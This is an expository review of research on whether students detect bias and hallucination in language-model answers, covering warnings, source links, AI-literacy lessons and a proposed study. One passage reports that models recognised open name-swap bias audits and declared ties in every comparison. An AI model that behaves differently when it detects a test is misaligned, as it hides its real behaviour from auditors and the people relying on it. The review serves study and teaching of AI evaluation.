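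Some students asked the model to elaborate, which may do more harm than good. Steyvers's participants became more confident after longer explanations but judged no better. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study by Pareek and colleagues in which an AI's explanations increased people's trust whether or not the AI was right. The extra text can help a student who knows enough to spot a contradiction in it, but other students will probably just find the answer more convincing.

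Some students asked the model how confident it was. The answer may be somewhat informative, since models' internal probabilities are better than chance at indicating whether an answer is correct. But in the research that Steyvers and colleagues review, a model's stated confidence is generally less accurate than those probabilities, which students don't normally see. Asking for sources is useful if the student then opens them, because she can check the answer without relying on the model.

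Repeating a question is not a good test for bias, because a systematically biased model tends to show the same bias each time. A student who asks three times for a list of great leaders and gets mostly white men each time may take the agreement as a sign that the list is sound.

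## Whether the gap carries over from bias to hallucination

Asking a model again can reveal an invented reference but rarely reveals bias, so a student who is bad at noticing bias might still be fairly good at noticing hallucinations. One could also reasonably argue that she will be bad at both.

### The argument and what it supports

1. Biased answers and false answers come in the same fluent prose.
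2. Students judge both by whether they seem plausible.
3. Plausibility is a poor guide for a student who doesn't know the subject.
4. So students who miss bias will also miss hallucinations.

The premise about fluent prose holds because a model writes both kinds of answer by the same process. The premise about plausibility is mostly true of students who only read the answer, but not of those who look things up.

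The interviews in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* give some support to the premise about knowledge. Most of the 25 participants said they recognised bias because they knew the topic, and most said the same about errors. But the useful knowledge wasn't always the same. One participant said that belonging to an oppressed group made sexism and racism easier to notice, which wouldn't help with finding a wrong formula. Conversely, a physics student may spot a wrong sign in an equation but miss that every scientist in the examples is a man.

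The conclusion can also mean either that students as a group miss a lot of both bias and hallucination, or that the students who miss bias are the same ones who miss hallucinations. The premises support the first reading fairly well. The second requires the same students to lack both kinds of knowledge, and nothing in the argument supports that.

Students who overestimate how well they detect bias could also overestimate how well they detect hallucinations. But they have fewer chances to learn that they missed a slant than that they missed a factual error, so their confidence may be even less accurate for bias.

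### Where the two flaws differ

Suppose a student asks a language model for ten papers on sleep and memory. She can search for each title to see which ones don't exist. The search is worth doing because *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that, across ten models, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5).

Even if all ten papers exist, the list may still favour recent, much-cited or English-language work. A student can't detect such a bias by checking each paper's webpage, because that requires knowing what the list left out. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course that covers both these biases and types of hallucination.

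Some hallucinations are hard to look up, though. The same course counts "false consensus" as a hallucination, meaning that the model reports agreement among researchers where there is none. Such a claim is slanted as well as false, and checking it means reading much of the literature. Flawed reasoning is also hard to look up. The argument that the gap carries over from bias to hallucination is therefore stronger for these flaws than for fake references.

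Students can also test for bias. In *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), students tested AI output systematically in 55% of the submissions for one assignment, and some varied their prompts to expose colour bias in image generators. But testing takes more work than a search, and detecting a small bias may take hundreds of answers.

People also agree more about what is false than about what is unfair, at least for simple facts. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that even specialists use the word "hallucination" differently, so a test of hallucination detection also needs to define the word.

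A reader's own experience probably affects judgments of bias more than judgments of accuracy. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewers showed participants ChatGPT's stories about men, women, non-binary people and unspecified "persons". Several non-binary and transgender participants found the stories about non-binary people condescending or stereotyped, while two men saw nothing wrong with them. The groups had similar views of ChatGPT's accuracy. However, participants judged accuracy largely from memory and bias partly from stories in front of them, so the comparison is uneven.

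Prior beliefs affect judgments of fact too. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research in which beliefs influenced people's trust in an answer more than verifiable evidence did. A student who wants a statistic to be true may not check it, but if she does, she can still learn from the source that it is wrong.

### What each side predicts

If one skill catches both flaws, researchers should get different results from those they would get if the skills are separate.

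| Test | One shared skill | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the same students' scores on both flaws | Students who are good at one are good at the other | Little connection among students with equal knowledge |
| Let students use a search engine | Helps with both | Helps mainly with hallucinations |
| Show a second answer with only the person's group changed | Helps with both | Helps mainly with bias |
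| Compare students with opposing politics | Similar differences for both | Larger differences for bias |
| Have students practise spotting fake references | They also get better at spotting bias | They get better only at spotting fake references |

The tests with the search engine and the second answer are about ways of checking, so their results could suggest that detecting bias and detecting hallucination are separate skills even if the same close reading catches both. Comparing the scores is the most direct way to test whether the skills are separate.

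A student who is wary of language models in general might also catch many biased answers and many hallucinated ones, even if she were no better than others at telling good answers from bad. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, people who said they knew more about bias in language models had less trust in both the models' performance and their morality.

### Evidence on both flaws

Users seem to treat bias and hallucination as different problems, as most participants in the ChatGPT interviews did. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) found something similar among 44 students, mostly master's students in instructional technology. The students used a chatbot for a course project and had to explain why they accepted or adapted its suggestions. Lee and Yu identified eight criteria in the students' explanations and chats, and listed accuracy and bias separately.

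Students who have separate criteria may not be able to apply them. One student asked "Is it neutral or biased?", but others whom Lee and Yu place under bias were asking how to make their own lessons inclusive. The study didn't test whether students found the flaws in the suggestions, and the chatbot prompted them to look by asking for an explanation.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), which covers only hallucinations, surveyed 192 people about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Most lived in Germany or Switzerland, and 26% were students. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations. About 68% said they had come across some, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One person wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% may also have come across hallucinations without noticing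 them.

Of the participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These answers support the premise about plausibility, as does one participant's comment about checking answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a filter when people can't verify an answer, but warn that it can also create false confidence.

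In the same survey, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they sometimes did, and 11% said they never did. The 38% figure is probably too high, since some people who said they always verified answers also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. A quarter of participants said they checked more when a mistake would matter more, for instance in a university essay.

The survey had no questions about bias, but one answer suggests how detection might carry over. A participant wanted several sources because the information could otherwise be "too one-sided". Someone who checks facts this way may find the missing side of an argument without having suspected bias, which wouldn't happen if they only looked up a disputed date on one webpage.

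Comparing detection rates from different studies doesn't settle whether the gap carries over. In the statistics study by Li and colleagues, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a five-condition experiment with 2,012 adults, accuracy at detecting bias ranged from 2.9% to 35.1%. The 15% falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any low rate. The twelvefold difference within one experiment also shows how much the result depends on the set-up.

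Some evidence links bias and hallucination in the models' output. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found that anti-stereotype bias increased hallucinations, while pro-stereotype bias reduced them. If that holds for coursework, false facts would be a poor warning sign of stereotyping. The finding doesn't show whether readers who miss bias also miss hallucinations.

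### A study that could test the link

No study appears to have measured how well the same people detect both bias and hallucinations. Researchers could test this by giving students 40 answers on a subject they are taking. Ten would be slanted, ten would contain a false claim or an invented source, and 20 would be sound. Each kind of flaw needs its own ten sound answers, because with a shared set the same false alarms would enter both scores and make the two skills look related.

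Each topic should have different versions for different students, so that an answer about rent control is slanted for some, false for others and sound for the rest. The researchers could set a standard for slant by keeping only answers that judges from both political sides classify the same way. Students would first turn a few extra answers into notes, which would show what they correct without being asked. They would then judge the 40 answers and give their confidence as a percentage, so that the study could compare overconfidence for the two flaws.

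The researchers would also need to test the students' knowledge of the subject and their ability to find typing errors. If finding typing errors predicts both scores as well as the scores predict each other, general carefulness alone may explain the link.

A study of about 85 students would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the scores. But ten flawed answers measure a student's skill only roughly, and this noise makes any real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. A result near zero from a small study would therefore be weak evidence that the skills are unrelated.

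### How often models are wrong in 2026

Another difference from bias is that hallucination rates have been falling fast on several tests. The current rates are easy to misread because each test uses a different denominator.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of only those it failed to answer correctly.

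The test's net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, gives a better idea of how many wrong answers a user would see. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, more than any other model, and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which, together with its 11% hallucination rate, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 thus gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also over four times as many wrong ones, because it less often declined to answer.

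Artificial Analysis reported a lowest hallucination rate of 17% on an earlier 2026 version of the test, though the questions have changed since. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives rates from 22% to 94% for 26 models. A student can't tell from these rates how many of the answers she gets will be wrong, since she may ask easier questions and use a model that searches the web.

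In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing available. It found at least one major false claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model and 4.8% from the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for the previous model. But this test seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, so the rate is weak evidence of how accurately it answers questions about history or chemistry. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the published figure changed to 2% and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI hadn't published the number of test items.

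Language models now produce few or no hallucinations on some tests. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations in October 2025, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 produced none in June 2026.

### Why rarer errors make a warning sign less useful

Suppose a student flags 15% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. (The 15% matches the statistics study, and the 5% is invented.) If p is the share of answers that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of her flags that are correct is

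pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

| Out of 1,000 answers | 20% are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong answers missed | 170 | 17 |
| Right answers flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 43% | 6% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are right | 82% | 98% |

Nearly half of the answers the student flags are wrong when she uses the less accurate model, but only three of 52 are wrong when she uses the better one. She may well conclude that her suspicions are worthless, even though her skill hasn't changed. If 2% of physics solutions were wrong, even the engineering students who rejected 92% of wrong solutions and 21% of right ones would be correct in only about 8% of their flags.

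When a student isn't suspicious of an answer, it is only slightly more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. The chance rises from 80% to 82% with the worse model and barely changes from 98% with the better one.

The better model still does much less harm if its errors are equally serious, because the student misses 17 wrong answers instead of 170. Even if she stopped checking, she would miss only 20, and she would have to ask more than eight times as many questions to miss 170. The danger is that she starts using the model for work where a single error does great harm.

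Her hit rate may not stay at 15%, however. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which found that people searching images miss a target more often when it is rare, and a 2013 study that found the same in newly trained airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images also missed more targets, and raised fewer false alarms, as targets became rarer. When 10% of the images contained a target, people in one of the studies missed more than half.

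When people miss more but raise fewer false alarms, they seem to have become less ready to say "yes", and they may be just as able to tell the images apart. If the student's hit rate fell from 15% to 8% in this way, her false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 2%. If 2% of answers were wrong, she would catch one or two of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers instead of three, and still only about 7% of her flags would be correct.

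If the effect carries over from searching images to reading answers, experiments in which half the answers are wrong will overestimate how many errors students catch with a good model. It may not carry over, because a student may not know what the error looks like, whereas an airport screener knows what a knife looks like.

Asking classmates may not help either if the group goes with the majority. In the image-labelling studies, majority votes missed even more of the rare targets than individuals did. If three students each have a 60% chance of missing an error, independently of one another, a majority will miss it 65% of the time. If they instead look up any answer that at least one of them doubts, the chance that all three miss the error is 22%, though they will also check more answers that are correct.

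This arithmetic doesn't apply neatly to bias. A false claim appears in a particular answer, so researchers can count how many answers contain one. But if a model writes 70% of its practice problems about men, the bias is in the set as a whole, and there may be no single problem that a student should flag.

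## What warnings, comparison and training change

People become less ready to object when errors are rare, and a warning is the easiest way to counter this. ChatGPT already shows users a warning that it can make mistakes. A student who takes it seriously might get better at telling bad answers from good ones, or might just doubt every answer a little more.

### A disclaimer in every reply

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a more persistent warning in spring 2024 with 199 students in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a hard multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For one group, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check what it had written.

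The tutor performed poorly on this question. Revising lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimers and by 0.14 among the others. This difference is only suggestive (p = 0.06), though the paper's discussion presents it as an established improvement.

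Students who saw disclaimers also changed slightly fewer of their choices, 1.04 compared with 1.26, which could easily be chance. Changing fewer choices would by itself have reduced the loss in proportion, from 0.14 to about 0.12. The rest of the difference, if real, would have to come from better changes. These students also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, so they may have questioned it more closely.

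The experiment can't show whether the disclaimers improved detection, because the tutor tended to mislead students on this question and they were usually right to keep their first answer. A disclaimer that made students ignore good advice as well as bad would have looked just as helpful. A current model would probably do better on the question, so a disclaimer would have fewer mistakes to prevent.

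*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, a more recent study by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, tested a warning with hints that contained no errors. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practised equations with a tutoring system whose hints came from a cartoon fox. Some pupils read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages.

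The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). Their error rate and the time they spent on each step did not change significantly. The researchers had written all the hints and put no mistakes in them, so the study can't show whether the warning changed how well pupils detect errors. The extra hints also came from the fox, so a pupil who doubted one hint and asked for another was consulting the same source again.

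Stronger warnings can make people worse at using AI advice. TRR 318, a research programme based at Paderborn University, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that got worse over time. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. The system was not a language model, but people also had to decide when to overrule it.

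### Why a warning can protect an answer but not an opinion

In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings did not stop a slanted writing assistant from shifting people's attitudes. That may not conflict with the Toronto researchers' result, since chance could explain the smaller loss of marks. But if the Toronto disclaimers did work, one likely reason is that students had answered the question before opening the tutor, so they could act on the disclaimer by leaving their answer unchanged.

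Someone writing about the death penalty with a biased assistant has no earlier draft to return to, and the assistant's arguments may already feel like her own. The timing of the warnings also differed, since the tutor repeated its disclaimer in every reply, while Williams-Ceci's participants got one warning before or after writing.

The loss-framed warnings at Hasselt raised ratings of bias, but a student could rate the list of great leaders as highly biased and still copy the names into her essay.

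### Links and admissions of doubt

A source link lets a student check a particular claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 American adults, not a student sample. Each person answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, using prepared replies from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, three links, or both.

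In the table, "rejected" means the person's final answer differed from Theta's. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from pooled percentages.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| An explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

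A negative d′ means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. It was negative here because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Adding links to a bare answer raised d′ by about 0.5 and hardly moved the criterion, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more suspicious. Explanations mostly made people less willing to reject any answer, right or wrong.

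Even so, people with links and no explanation accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers to those questions than people without links (5.43 versus 4.92 out of 7). Some participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible. All the links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages. A chatbot that attached bad links to a wrong answer might gain trust without giving the student any way to discover the error.

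Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they hadn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may account for only part of the difference.

Opening links also took time. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Suppose a student opened links for 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy. She would spend over an hour and a half longer and would answer correctly about one more of the 10 questions the model got wrong and about six more of the other 90. That is too little gain for the time on routine questions, but it may be worthwhile for the few claims on which an essay depends.

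Readers can sometimes find an error in a reply without checking another source. One of Theta's replies stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them there. Contradictions like this helped readers, but people still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

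A model can also say that it is unsure. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite *I'm Not Sure, But*, by Kim, Liao and colleagues, as evidence that such statements reduce reliance on unreliable answers. The research that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues review suggests that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help. In Denecke and Gabarron's medical exchanges, tentative wording hardly changed how confident the chatbot sounded. If a model says "I'm not sure" equally often with right and wrong answers, the phrase works like a general disclaimer. It can improve detection only if it appears more often with wrong answers.

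### Making a hidden pattern visible

Links don't help much when students can detect bias only by comparing two answers. They have to ask for the second answer themselves, for instance the same career plan with a man's name instead of a woman's, or the best case against rent control as well as the case for it.

Reversing the viewpoint is useful even if a student does it only once. If a new chat gives her five good arguments against rent control that the first answer left out, she can check them and put them in her essay without having to prove that the first answer was slanted.

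Swapping a name takes more work because the two plans may differ by chance. Suppose she asks for five plans under each name, in separate chats, and five of the ten recommend a caring job. If the name makes no difference, all five recommendations would fall under the same name about once in 126 times. But a split of at least four to one would happen about one time in five, so it would be weak evidence of bias.

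A student testing for bias should also avoid putting two names in one prompt and asking the model to compare them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. However, the models nearly always recognised an open test of this kind, and they declared a tie in every comparison of otherwise identical applications, whether the detail that varied was race or a hobby. From such a tie, the student would learn little about how the model treats either name when it sees only one.

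A single pair of names is also a narrow test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could even reverse the apparent bias. Even if Emily and Lakisha get similar feedback, a different pair of names or an explicit description of the student might still produce a difference.

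Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not expose every error. Before testing their students, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each. It was right every time on 11 questions and never right on three. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Another model might give a different answer, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake or a bias.

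The University of the Basque Country's *How to detect and manage bias in AI* advises students to compare several answers and look for repeated patterns. This is sensible, since a repeated pattern is a reason to suspect bias. The guide doesn't report any test of whether students who follow it notice more bias.

People seem to notice more when they can see two sets of outputs together, at least with images. A participant in *WeAudit* (2025), a study of a tool for examining image generators, thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw that the pictures for "Indian people" were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports that users submitted, 74% compared outputs from different prompts. The tool was designed for such comparisons, so this figure doesn't measure how much comparing outputs improved detection.

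*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes a workshop in which 17 teenagers, most of whom had some computing experience, tried to make an image generator and two search tools produce something wrong or harmful. When they tried again after a 15-minute lesson on bias, the share of their prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48%. Later, they used a tool that showed two sets of generated images side by side. One girl compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and saw that most of the soccer players were male and most of the dancers were female.

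The researchers agreed that there was some harm in 19 of the 20 reports the teenagers wrote with the tool. But the workshop had no control group, and the teenagers had just seen examples of the kind of bias they were looking for. The lesson may also have distracted them from other flaws. Fact-checking prompts fell from 17% to 5% of all prompts, and misinformation fell from 40% to 23% of the problems the teenagers identified.

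No experiment seems to have measured whether comparing text answers helps university students detect bias. Such an experiment would need to include pairs of answers that differ only by chance, because students who have just learned to compare answers may see bias in every difference.

### Lessons about how models work

An AI-literacy lesson can raise hits and false alarms together, as the invented warning did. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

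| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Approximate c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The small rise in hits could easily be chance, but the rise in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The text seems to have made pupils more likely to object without making them better at finding errors. With only 36 pupils, the fall in d′ may also be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of right ones, so slowing down didn't clearly help either.

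This trade-off looks worse when the model is usually right. If 10 of 100 recommendations were wrong and these rates stayed the same, pupils who had read the AI-literacy text would accept about one fewer wrong recommendation and reject about 16 more right ones. The harm depends on what students do after rejecting an answer. A student who rejects a right answer and then looks it up loses only time. In the experiment, however, pupils who rejected a recommendation had to choose from options that no longer included ChatGPT's answer, so rejecting a right one guaranteed a mistake.

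Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, but they note that such studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

A longer and more practical lesson had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how models fail, where they judged answers together and practised revising prompts and asking follow-up questions. Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

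Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the control group. Both groups accepted complete prompts about equally often (74% in the workshop group and 79% in the control group). Workshop pupils had a higher average d′ for telling the two kinds of prompt apart (0.53, compared with 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This d′ measures how well pupils detected flaws in prompts, not in answers. When judging answers to prompts they had accepted, workshop pupils distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts, which suggests some improvement in evaluating answers.

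The clearest change was in how often pupils asked follow-up questions. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked one 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, a large effect (0.80 standard deviations). Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the problems they noticed more than it helped them notice problems.

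The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers did not test the pupils again after those two days, and Puppart and Aru tested theirs immediately after the reading. Neither study therefore shows whether the effects last.

Self-ratings would not have shown most of what changed in the French study. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did. This makes it harder to interpret studies such as *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), in which people who took a role-playing lesson about how models learn scored higher on an AI-literacy scale. The evidence on teacher training has a similar problem. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between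 Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that it rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what teachers do afterwards.

### Practice on errors, and knowing the subject

Ordinary use of AI doesn't seem to train students to find errors. Among the 38 engineering students tested by Deutsch and Oca, those who used AI more often tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). Those who were more confident of detecting hallucinations also did somewhat worse, though this result could more easily be due to chance. Frequent users may have known less physics to begin with, and the test had only four solutions.

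Students using AI alone rarely find out what they missed, but they can in a class exercise. *Spot the Error* (Moghaddam, 2025) describes one for a linguistics course with 50 students. Small groups look for inconsistencies, hallucinations and overconfident claims in an AI answer and explain what is wrong. They then return to the course material to correct the answer, so they learn the subject as well as caution.

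If every practice answer contains errors, a student can succeed by objecting to everything. Teachers could avoid rewarding this by including sound answers, telling students afterwards which were which, and deducting marks for false alarms. A test a few weeks later with new answers would show whether the practice had made students better at telling sound answers from flawed ones or only more suspicious. No controlled study seems to have done all this with chatbot answers.

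Teachers can also require students to check a chatbot's output, whether or not they notice a problem first. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to check that every suggested citation was accurate and relevant. This should catch invented papers, but checking takes time and doesn't show what the chatbot left out.

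Teaching the subject before allowing the chatbot should help with more kinds of error, because a student who knows the material can notice a misread question or a missing argument. Prior knowledge helped learners recognise faulty feedback in the maths study by Steinbach and colleagues. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts et al., 2025) had students solve Python problems with both accurate and misleading advice, and included programming knowledge among the possible predictors of which advice they believed. Using both kinds of advice makes it possible to distinguish justified trust from blanket trust or distrust. But the study can't show what teaching would change, because students who know more may also be more careful or more interested.

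A randomised trial could settle this without adding any teaching. Half of the seminar groups in a course could use a chatbot from the first week, and the other half only after learning the basics. At the end of term, both halves could judge the same mix of sound, biased and false answers.
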